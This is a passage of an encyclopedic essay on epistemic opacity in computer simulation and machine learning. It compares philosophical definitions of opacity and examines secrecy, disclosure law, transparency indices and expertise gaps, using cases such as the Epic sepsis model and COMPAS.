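# Kinds and sources of opacity in computer simulation and machine learning

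## What it means for a computation to be opaque

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know or understand its relevant steps or workings. The term comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, and researchers now apply it to machine learning as well. Opacity matters because scientists and institutions act on the output of programs that nobody can follow from start to finish, such as climate models and credit-scoring systems. Beisbart notes in *Opacity thought through* (2021) that philosophers have rarely disputed that simulations are opaque. They do disagree about where the opacity comes from, and a fair part of that disagreement arises because they use the word in different ways.

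### A simulation and a trained model of the same cup

A simulation is a computer program that traces the behaviour of a system step by step from a model its authors wrote down. Scientists first used simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). A cooling cup of coffee will do as an example. By Newton's law of cooling, the coffee loses heat at a rate proportional to the gap between its own temperature and the room's. For a room at 20 degrees Celsius, a programmer can turn that into a rule for one small step in time:

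$$T_{\text{next}} = T - k\,(T - 20)\,\Delta t$$

Here *T* is the coffee's temperature, Δ*t* is the step length in minutes, and *k* is a constant that sets how fast this cup loses heat. If *k* is 0.1 and the coffee starts at 90 degrees, the first one-minute step lowers the temperature by 7 degrees and the second by 6.3. After ten steps, the program prints 44.4.

This particular equation also has an exact solution, a formula that gives the temperature at any moment without stepping through time. At ten minutes, it gives 45.8. The program is off by 1.3 degrees because it uses one-minute steps. With steps of a tenth of a minute, it gives 45.6. This kind of comparison is part of verification, which means checking that a program solves its intended equations accurately enough. Validation means checking that a model represents its real target well enough for the purpose, which here requires measuring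 the temperature of an actual cup of coffee. Real coffee also loses heat by evaporation, which the equation does not treat separately, so a program that passes every verification test could still be off by several degrees.

A trained model is a function with numerical settings, called weights, that an algorithm has fitted to data. To train one to predict how coffee cools, someone records the starting temperature, room temperature, minutes elapsed and final temperature for a few thousand cups. A small neural network (a chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps) takes the first three numbers and predicts the fourth. Its few hundred weights start at random values. The training algorithm compares the predictions with the measurements, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished network may well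 be more accurate than the simulation, even in accounting for evaporation. But nobody wrote a law of cooling into it, and probably no single weight corresponds to *k*. There is also less to verify, because the network isn't supposed to solve a cooling equation. Most of the checking consists of testing the network on cups that were not in the training data.

Reliability is how often a method gives correct results under stated conditions, for example accurate to within one degree for open mugs in rooms between 15 and 25 degrees. Trust is people's reliance on a method, and it is warranted when they have good grounds for it. People may trust an unreliable program because its graphics look convincing, or ignore a reliable one because nobody has given them a reason to use it. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, warns that the results of simulations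 "are not automatically reliable", unlike those of simple computations. Someone has to make a simulation reliable and then show that it is. The most obvious way to show this is to look inside the program and check it, which opacity makes difficult.

### Steps that a person does not know

Most of the debate goes back to *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), a reply to critics who saw little philosophical novelty in simulation. Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not, at that time, know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Opacity is therefore relative to both a person and a time. The coffee program is opaque to a visitor who has seen only the final number, but stops being opaque to her once she has read the code and worked through the ten steps. Not knowing even one of the relevant elements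 is enough to make a process opaque to her. Humphreys leaves it to readers to define partial and full versions of opacity if they want them.

Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when a person's nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements of a process. He thinks most of computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He argues that before the 1940s, scientists had no way to automate the route from theory to application that put parts of it completely beyond human reach. He also distinguishes essential opacity from the effects of the division of labour. No one person in a large collaboration understands the whole, but the members understand it between them, and he thinks opacity in computing has very different sources.

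His 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* described opacity more loosely. In the wording that Beisbart quotes, most steps of a simulation "are not open to direct inspection and verification". A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies two ways this can happen. A process may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link inputs to outputs. The second seems to fit the coffee network better than the coffee simulation, although a trained network, which nobody wrote by hand, is strictly speaking an explicit algorithm too.

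It is unclear how strong "impossible" is meant to be. Humphreys grants that if mathematicians found exact solutions for equations that now need a computer, the relation between model and application would no longer be opaque. This is a little hard to reconcile with a definition that appeals to the knower's nature, because human nature would not have changed. Perhaps the two are compatible because, just as no one who has the coffee formula needs the ten steps, an exact solution would make the billions of computing steps irrelevant, even though they would remain as unknowable as before.

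If so, much depends on what counts as "relevant", and Beisbart criticizes the definition on this point. A simulation has no single natural division into elements. Someone could describe a climate run as one big computation, a series of states of the atmosphere, or a very large number of single additions. If the elements are large, they are relevant, but there are few of them and their outcomes appear in the output that scientists examine, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, no human being can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so opacity still does not follow. Letting relevance depend on what the person wants to find out does not help, because a process would then become transparent to anyone who did not care about it. Beisbart also argues that "knowing" an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or whether its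 result is correct, and that each reading yields a different notion of opacity.

### A justification that no one can survey

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) had already offered a repair by replacing the vague terms one at a time. They treat a computation as a justification, meaning an argument whose premises are the model and the starting conditions and whose conclusion is the output. The "relevant elements" are the steps in between. A person can fail to know these steps in two ways. She may have no access to them, because the machine produces and discards them faster than she can follow. Or she may have access to all of them but be unable to check each one against the rules.

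Durán and Formanek borrow the term "surveyable" from the philosophy of mathematics. Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. His example of a proof that fails this test was the proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer had to establish a property of more than a thousand configurations. Durán and Formanek define a process as opaque if the person "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification.

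The wording is slightly off in two places. Taken literally, the "and" would require both failures, but their argument treats either one as enough. They also call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and checkable in finite time, a standard that any program that eventually stops would meet. To exclude programs too long for people to check, they need their further remark that the length and time allowed depend on the agent. In Beisbart's more useful restatement, a computation is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand.

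Durán and Formanek illustrate a process that is not opaque with a programmer who knows the logical circuitry of her processor and writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world". She can justify every step without rechecking the parts she already understands, but she could not do this for longer programs. They then consider what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. If it meant logically impossible, hardly any process would qualify, because the idea of a person checking a trillion additions involves no contradiction. If it depended on the essence of human beings, someone would have to decree what that essence is. They choose a common-sense reading, on which it means impossible for a person with finite time, space and mental capacity. Most processes in computational science are then essentially opaque to us, so a sceptic could say that no one is justified in believing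 the results. Durán and Formanek respond with computational reliabilism, the view that a result is justified if a reliable computational process produced it, even if that process is opaque.

Beisbart concedes that this avoids his dilemma about large and small elements, because however one divides a climate run, the pieces are either too big or too many to check by hand. But he objects that if opacity means that no one can check the derivation by hand, it is just the reason verification needs tests, which modellers have long known how to run. They give the program problems with known solutions, much as one tests the coffee program against the coffee formula. He adds that validation has little to do with opacity in this sense, although Durán and Formanek include it in their remedy. For example, whether evaporation matters to a real cup of coffee does not affect whether anyone can check the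 arithmetic.

### Not understanding why the result arose

His deeper objection is that both definitions build one cause of opacity into the meaning of the word. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. At some step a variable is larger than 1 because, one step earlier, it was above 0.8 and two others were above 0.1. Susan knows all of these facts, but she does not necessarily grasp that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. Nor can she necessarily tell what would have happened if a particular computation had gone wrong. The first claim is debatable, since checking a step normally involves seeing what it follows from. The second is stronger, because someone can have a complete record of what happened without being able to work out what would have happened otherwise.

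Beisbart starts from the ordinary sense of "opaque", hard to see through or hard to understand. He defines the application of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why the outcome arose. He means scientists who have built the setup, know the model and its implementation, and have just run it for the first time. A method is as opaque as its typical applications.

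His account depends mostly on the pairing of knowing with understanding, and his example shows how much the two can differ. The British climate model HadCM3 projected that global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. One could try to explain this number through the physics of the hardware or the sequence of computations, but either explanation would be far too long for a human being to know. One could also explain it in terms of the model, by citing the starting conditions, the equations, and the fact that the program solves the equations well enough. A scientist can know all of that, with verification establishing the last part, so knowing why the model gave 0.44 is not especially hard.

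Understanding why also includes being able to handle similar cases, according to the philosopher Alison Hills, whose work Beisbart draws on. A scientist who understood the figure could say roughly how it would move if someone changed the way the model treats clouds. She could also say what change would have produced 0.32 metres instead. According to Beisbart, both inferences are extremely difficult for anyone, at the level of the hardware, the computations or the model.

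Climate scientists can and do change the cloud scheme and run the program again, but Beisbart argues that this takes too much computing time to count as easy. He cites about four hours of processor time per simulated month for a low-resolution version of HadCM3 on a single processor core; at that rate, a 400-year run would take more than two years. He allows that many runs give modellers a feel for the model, but says this is mostly a qualitative sense of what increases and what decreases. The argument from computing time does not apply to a program that finishes in a millisecond. Whether such a program is opaque depends on whether a scientist who can rerun it at will has understood it or has merely found a quick way to look up answers. Beisbart leaves open whether the knower should be the human being alone or the human being plus the machine.

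His definition considers only scientists who already know the model and its implementation, so it does not directly apply to a loan applicant whose bank will not disclose how it scores her. The scoring program might be simple and completely clear to the people who wrote it, so to describe her situation we need to treat opacity as relative to a person, as Humphreys does.

### One small program, three verdicts

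The three definitions give mostly the same results for the ten-step coffee program and for HadCM3, but they differ on cases in between, such as the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In this model, squares of two colours sit on a chessboard, and each has a preference about how many of its neighbours should share its colour. In each round, the squares move according to their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schelling found even mild preferences led to fully segregated boards.

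Suppose a run takes twenty rounds, and a student has a printout of every round but has not read it yet. With 64 squares in each round, she would have about 1,300 small checks to make, which would take a weekend. By Humphreys's definition, the run is opaque to her now because she does not know the steps, but it is not essentially opaque. For Durán and Formanek, it is not opaque at all, because she has access to every step and can check each by hand.

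By Sunday evening she has checked them all, and the run is no longer opaque on either definition. Yet she may still have no idea why mild preferences produced two solid blocks of colour, or what the board would have looked like with a slightly lower threshold. By Beisbart's standard the run was somewhat opaque on Saturday morning and is so still, since his question concerns what scientists in general find difficult and her weekend does not change that. (He makes a similar point with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by very simple rules, whose outcomes people nonetheless struggle to understand.)

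So when one researcher claims that well-documented code removes opacity and another denies it, both may be right. It seems best to keep Humphreys's reference to a particular person and time, adopt Beisbart's idea that a person can know the steps and still lack understanding, and treat unsurveyability as one important way for a process to become opaque. Broadly defined, then, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know, or does not understand, its relevant steps or workings.

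### Two lists of sources

All three definitions mention a knower, but Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some instances of opacity in simulation and machine learning do not arise from the limitations of agents at all. Assessing this claim requires a list of possible sources of opacity, and two such lists have shaped the discussion.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) examines systems that classify and rank people and their activities, such as spam filters, fraud detection, search engines and credit scoring. It distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, when companies and states deliberately hide their algorithms. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when they can see it. The third is specific to machine learning and comes from the mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on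 a human scale. The coffee network is a small example of this mismatch. Its training algorithm adjusts hundreds of weights together to reduce one error figure, and nothing in that procedure favours weights that correspond to reasons a person would give.

Burrell does not define opacity itself, an omission that *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes. The same essay treats her machine-learning form of opacity as a variant of what Humphreys described. Beisbart says her account fits his own definition extremely well, because she writes of people who receive a classification with no concrete sense of how or why it came about. Both readings are fair, since her list of the causes of opacity works with either definition.

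The other list comes from Kaminski, Resch and Küster (2018), in *Mathematische Opazität*, a German article in the yearbook *Arbeit und Spiel*. They distinguish technical, social and mathematical opacity and ask which is peculiar to computer simulation. They conclude that technical and social opacity matter a great deal but also occur elsewhere, while mathematical opacity, which concerns the equations that simulations use, is a new lack of transparency in scientific method.

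They open with a case from climate research that shows why such a list is useful. Researchers ran the same program four times on the same machine, with the same starting and boundary conditions, and got four different distributions of water vapour near the equator. The results stayed within certain bounds but differed in kind as well as in amount. Nobody could say for certain why. The cause might have been mathematical, an instability in the numerical method, or technical, with the machine rounding numbers differently from run to run, and each would need a different remedy. No one could redo the calculation by hand, and a fifth run on another machine would not have settled which result was correct.

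Kaminski, Resch and Küster use "social" in a narrow sense. They ask why scientists can no longer follow and justify every step of their own method, so their social opacity is best read as an effect of the division of labour, in which each specialist relies on colleagues whose work she cannot judge. Their question does not cover a firm that conceals its code from outsiders. Burrell takes the outsider's position and lists concealment first. Her list omits the gap between equations and computed results because the systems she studies do not start from equations of that sort.

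Later authors have drawn finer divisions, but these two lists supply most of what is needed. The main change needed is to split the machine-learning form that Burrell describes, since a person may not understand a finished network, or why training produced it rather than another. "Social opacity" can then be broadened to cover all opacity that comes from people and institutions, including concealment, which makes six sources in total.

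| Source | What the person does not know or understand | Kind of opacity | Place in the two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | What an owner or a state conceals | Social | Burrell |
| Missing expertise | What people with other training know | Social | Both |
| Code and hardware | What the software layers and the machine do | Technical | Kaminski, Resch and Küster |
| Mathematics | How the computed results relate to the model's equations | Mathematical | Kaminski, Resch and Küster |
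| Trained models | How a large set of weights yields its output | Scale | Burrell |
| Learning | How the weights developed during training | Learning | Not separate in either |

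## Secrecy as the source of opacity

Secrecy, the first source of opacity on Burrell's list, differs from the others because somebody already has the missing knowledge or could look it up. Pasquale, a law professor, makes the best-known case for blaming secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit scoring, search engines and finance.

### Opacity that somebody imposes

Pasquale starts from a remark by Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, that modern markets are "unredeemably opaque" even to regulators. Regulating markets would have little point if they were opaque by nature, but financiers may keep their dealings opaque on purpose to avoid regulation, and in that case the opacity is no reason to give up on regulating them. What outsiders can learn about a company depends largely on laws about trade secrets, privacy and freedom of information, which legislatures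 can change. This is also true of credit scores. A bad score can cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he will never find out exactly how the firm calculated it, although the firm knows a great deal about him.

Firms conceal information from outsiders through what Pasquale calls real secrecy, legal secrecy and obfuscation. Real secrecy uses a barrier, such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty to keep information private, like the one that forbids a bank employee to tell friends what is in a customer's account. Obfuscation hides information in a mass of other material, as when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages. Pasquale calls the result opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility".

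That definition counts only what can be remedied as opacity, so it can't settle how much of what people fail to understand can be remedied. Pasquale thinks secrecy matters more than complexity at technology companies, because a search engine's engineers at least work on a "closed system", their own company's copies of the web. He is more cautious about finance, where banks have responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated. He wants financial regulators to limit complexity itself, and suggests that they should perhaps forbid transactions that are too complex to explain to outsiders.

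Pasquale's argument is most convincing when the hidden thing is simple. Suppose a bank's score is a weighted sum of twelve facts about the applicant. If the bank published the weights, anyone with a calculator could work out why an applicant was refused and what would have changed the decision. The score is opaque to the applicant only because the bank withholds them. The argument is weaker for a trained model with billions of weights, which was rare when Pasquale wrote. But much of what outsiders want to know about such a model has little to do with its weights.

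### What a firm can withhold

Firms keep several different things secret, and "the algorithm" is too broad a term to distinguish them. A firm can disclose some of the items below and withhold the rest. Each item, if disclosed, would let an outsider check something different.

| Item | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|
| The fact that a system is in use | Whether a program had any part in a decision |
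| The inputs, and the outcome the model predicts | Whether it relies on facts it should not use, and whether it predicts the right thing |
| Code | Whether the program does what its documentation describes |
| Training data | Whether the people in the data resemble those the model will judge, and whether test questions slipped in |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input, without the owner's permission |
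| Test methods and results | Whether the claimed accuracy survives when someone else repeats the test |
| Records of use and incidents | How often the system fails after release |

The first item is easy to overlook. Pasquale mentions analytics firms that may score a worker as "unreliable" without ever telling her, so she does not know there is anything to ask about. Public debate focuses mostly on code, but for a trained model the code is often the least informative item. The code behind the coffee network would probably be a page of calls to standard software, and nobody could learn from it how warm the coffee will be.

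### Reasons for keeping a system secret

If the owner of a spam filter published its weights, spammers would rewrite their messages until they got through. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) list preventing such gaming among the motives for secrecy, alongside security, intellectual property and commercial advantage. They also list less respectable motives, such as escaping regulation and hiding unlawful behaviour.

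The gaming argument applies to fewer cases than its defenders tend to assume, because it works only if people can change an input without changing what the input stands for. A borrower cannot change her age, and if she improves her payment record by paying her bills on time, the lender gets what it wanted. A hospital patient has no reason to fool an alarm that detects infections. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg, whose work appears in the NYU Engelberg Center's *Trade Secret*, have developed a test for when automated decisions should trigger a duty to disclose despite concerns about gaming or trade secrets.

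Security is a better argument for secrecy, at least for some items. Pasquale himself accepts that the US government should not publish exactly what its agents look for in a terrorist. With trained models, the main worry is the weights, because a developer cannot recall them after release and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. This is a reason to withhold the weights, but not the overall results of accuracy tests.

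According to *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco et al., 2025), the economic rationale for trade secrecy is that it encourages firms to invest in innovation that society might otherwise go without. A company is less likely to spend a year cleaning hospital records if a competitor can copy the result the next day. But firms can use the same protection to stop journalists, watchdogs and criminal defendants from learning about dangerous or biased conduct. Ideally, the law would protect only beneficial secrets. The paradox the paper describes is that it is often very hard to tell whether a secret is beneficial without first disclosing and examining it.

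### Disclosure to a judge or a regulator

One way around the paradox is to show the secret to someone who has a duty to keep it, and European law has been moving in that direction. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because a credit agency's automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy, and she wanted to know why.

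The Court held that EU data protection law entitles her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. Such an explanation is closer to what Beisbart means by understanding than to a survey of the computation. If the agency believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs her interests against the agency's in the particular case. The Court also ruled out national provisions, like the one in Austrian law, under which trade secrets normally override the right to an explanation.

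That right belongs to individuals who face automated decisions, so it is not much use to a researcher who wants to test a whole system. The EU's AI Act covers whole models. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model and publish a summary of the content used for training. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, ask for access to source code, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

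Most of the information the Act requires from providers goes to officials, who must keep it confidential, so a hospital or a journalist may notice little difference.

### What the developers publish

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measure how much companies publicly disclose about their "foundation models", large models that serve as the basis for many products. They score each company on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that went into its main model (data, labour, computing power), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its training data, and another is whether outsiders could reproduce its risk tests. The team asks companies to submit reports, collects public information on those that don't, and lets companies respond before it finalises the scores.

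*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own results, reports that the 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40.69 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

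The 17-point fall overstates how much more secretive companies became. The team changed the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, including Meta, which lost 29, and Mistral, which lost 37. Stanford CRFM notes that only 30 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a system can perform well while its maker says little about it, so a low score does not show that a model performs badly.

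Some of this evidence supports Pasquale. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, and IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. (IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.) AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it could presumably still estimate them.

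In other cases, though, there may be no secret to reveal. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the questions it uses to test its models. Some companies may have measured the overlap and chosen not to disclose it, while others may never have measured it, and outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

Publishing the weights also removes less secrecy than one might expect. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish theirs, yet they scored 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and training code of a national model, which Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) calls unusual.

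### A sepsis alarm and its reported accuracy

Secrecy does not change a program's output. For example, an alarm goes off for the same patients whether or not their doctors know its formula. Pasquale fears that faulty data and defective models "can't be corrected when they are hidden", but the owner can still correct them if the owner notices the fault and has a reason to act.

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, released a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The program was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a risk score. It was opaque to outsiders mainly because it was proprietary. Its size can't have been the cause, because few kinds of trained model are simpler.

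Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The stays fell between December 2018 and October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports, and sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of them. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of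 the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The inputs may also have been a problem, because the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A model that relies on such orders can score well in a test while mostly flagging cases that doctors have already recognized. Anyone who knew the inputs and the definition of the outcome could have raised both doubts without seeing the model's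 weights.

This case supports Pasquale only in part. The Michigan team could find the problem while Epic's formula was still proprietary, because a hospital can compare a program's scores with its own patients' records. Any of the other hospitals could have done the same from 2018 onwards. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that hospitals commonly adopt tools of this kind without validating them locally. Local results matter because other outside tests of the same model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figures may have been accurate for its own three sites.

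In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a large set of decision trees. Each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the visits it flagged involved sepsis.

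Yet in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original. Its poor results had appeared in a leading medical journal four years earlier, so secrecy cannot explain why they kept it.

### Testing a closed system from outside

How much an outsider can learn by querying a closed system depends on what is inside it. Take a logistic regression with 30 yes-or-no inputs, where *p* is the risk it reports:

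$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{30}x_{30}$$

If a tester can submit made-up patients and see exact scores, one query with every input set to zero gives *b*₀. A second query, with only the first input set to one, gives *b*₀ + *b*₁, and so on. After 31 queries she has the entire formula. This works only because she knows the form of the equation. If the inputs could interact in arbitrary ways, she would have to try more than a billion combinations to be sure of the model's behaviour. Querying therefore works best when secrecy is the only source of opacity.

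A tester who can't recover the formula can still measure its accuracy on cases whose outcomes she knows, compare its error rates between groups, or change one input and see how the output changes. Some outputs can also be checked without any access to the model. A mathematician can check a model's proof by reading it, even if she can never run the model, but a risk score can't be checked by reading it.

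The developer of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, treats the way the program weighs its inputs as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless let judges consider its scores, provided that they received warnings about its limits. That year the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with their later records. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk score. ProPublica needed only the scores and the outcomes to find this disparity, but the comparison did not reveal how COMPAS weighs its inputs.

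ProPublica also concluded that Black defendants got higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin, Wang and Coker replied in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that this conclusion depended on assuming that age has a linear effect on scores, which does not seem to be true of COMPAS. They could not settle the question, because they too lacked many of the inputs. Mann and colleagues cite the reverse engineering of COMPAS as an example of a remedy for concealment, which seems to overstate its success given how much it left in dispute.

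Outside testing also depends on the owner's goodwill. An owner can limit the number of queries, forbid testing in its terms of use, or change the system during the test. Wan and colleagues award companies points for giving researchers free credits and for disclosing whether they would take legal action against good-faith testers.

With a copy of the weights, an auditor can run a fixed version of the model as often as she likes. She can also calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, which lets her search for failures instead of finding them by chance. Working out why the model fails is harder because of its size. With the training data, she could check whether the model did well on a test because the questions were in that data. Internal test results might save her from looking for failures the developer already knows about.

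### Whether insiders understand more

All this assumes that access to the inside of a system would reveal something useful. Lo argued in 2022 that a company's insiders have no distinct advantage in understanding a complex trained model over outsiders with equal access to its training. Programmers understand the logic of hand-written software well and outsiders don't, so it is easy to hide things in a large body of code. But in a trained model, most of the complexity is in the weights, which nobody can read. The remaining code is fairly short and relies on standard software libraries. Training also usually happens on different machines from the finished product, so an auditor can examine it separately.

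Lo argues that because the model is opaque to everyone, outside audits are easier to carry out and harder for companies to refuse. A small team can review how a company collected and cleaned its data, how it designed the training, and what the model predicts. The company cannot easily claim that such a review would expose trade secrets, because the model's complexity does not lie in its code or in a patentable algorithm. Lo would rather have governments require these audits than have researchers work on translating the model's workings into human terms.

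The point about weights is largely right, but the argument depends heavily on "equal access". A developer's staff have the data, the records of failed training runs and the internal test results, and they can retrain the model with one thing changed to see the effect. By Beisbart's standard, someone who can say what would have happened under different conditions understands more, even if she can't interpret any of the weights. Companies largely keep such data, records and test results secret.

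The claim about trade secrets looks weaker still. If the value of a model no longer lies in its code, it probably lies in the data and the training methods, and companies will guard those instead. Training data was among the least disclosed topics in all three editions of the transparency index. Training has also become more complex since 2022, so an auditor today would have more to read than Lo expected. Wan and colleagues describe artificially generated data and elaborate pipelines that involve reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

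These objections don't undermine Lo's case for audits, which depends only on the claim that auditors could learn something useful from the training process. His comparison also shows a limit of Pasquale's remedy. Full disclosure would let an outsider with the right training understand the model only as well as the developer's own engineers, who don't fully understand it themselves.

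## Missing expertise and the division of labour

Disclosure helps only people who can understand what is disclosed. Suppose the bank with the twelve-part credit score publishes its scoring program instead of the twelve weights. The program is several thousand lines long, and most of it fetches records or fills in missing entries. The applicant whom the bank refused can't understand it, but a programmer she hires might find the weights in an afternoon. Much opacity is like this, in that the same system is opaque to some people and clear to others because they have learned different things.

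### Laypeople, specialists and institutions

Burrell calls the applicant's problem technical illiteracy. She may be unable to read the code, and even after the programmer has found the weights, she needs some statistics to tell whether 0.3 is a large weight for late payments. Software that explains trained models may not help her either, since Mann and colleagues note that most of it is made for computer scientists and neglects the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions.

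Scientists who work with people from other fields are in much the same position. According to Mann and colleagues, Jebeile traces opacity in scientific collaborations to the division of labour, and holds that technology and institutional secrecy about data and instruments make it worse. Kaminski, Resch and Küster call the same dependence on colleagues social opacity. A scientist who lacks only the time to redo a colleague's work could do it in a free month, but not if she also lacked the colleague's training. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, follows the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht in calling a scientist's dependence opaque when she lacks that training.

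John Hardwig, who started the philosophical debate about this dependence in 1985, used the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. He concluded that nobody in such a collaboration has the full justification for its results, so either only the group knows them, or individuals can know things partly by trusting other people's word. A 2015 paper by the two largest detector teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors.

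An institution can also lose knowledge. Many businesses still run programs written in COBOL, a language from the 1950s that most curricula dropped decades ago. According to Mann and colleagues, the last generation of COBOL programmers is now retiring and companies lack people who can maintain the code. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL because the state's unemployment system was overloaded with pandemic claims.

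A new programmer or a language model can usually work out what each line of an old program does, but it is harder to work out why. A line that adds three days to every claim filed in December might reflect a repealed law, a holiday agreement or a mistake, and the code would look the same in each case. Mann and colleagues recommend good documentation and early training of successors, with reverse engineering as a fallback. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that documentation is not enough, because programmers know more about their program than they can write down. If he was right, it is more important for old and new staff to work together for a while.

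### A sea-level figure and the people behind it

Many kinds of specialist help produce a figure like the 0.44 metres of sea-level rise that the climate model HadCM3 projected. Imbert (2019) points out that the validity of simulation results depends on computational, mathematical, representational and social stages. Few people are competent to judge more than one or two of these. For a sea-level projection, the work is divided roughly as follows.

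| Part of the projection | Who can check it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Future emissions | Energy economists | Whether the assumed fuel use is plausible |
| Clouds | Cloud physicists | Whether the rule for cloud cover fits aircraft and satellite observations |
| Ocean | Oceanographers | Whether heat reaches deep water at a realistic rate |
| Land ice | Glaciologists | How much ice melts for each degree of warming |
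| Numerical method | Numerical analysts | Whether the stepwise solution stays close to the equations |
| Code | Software engineers | Whether the program does what the scientists specified |

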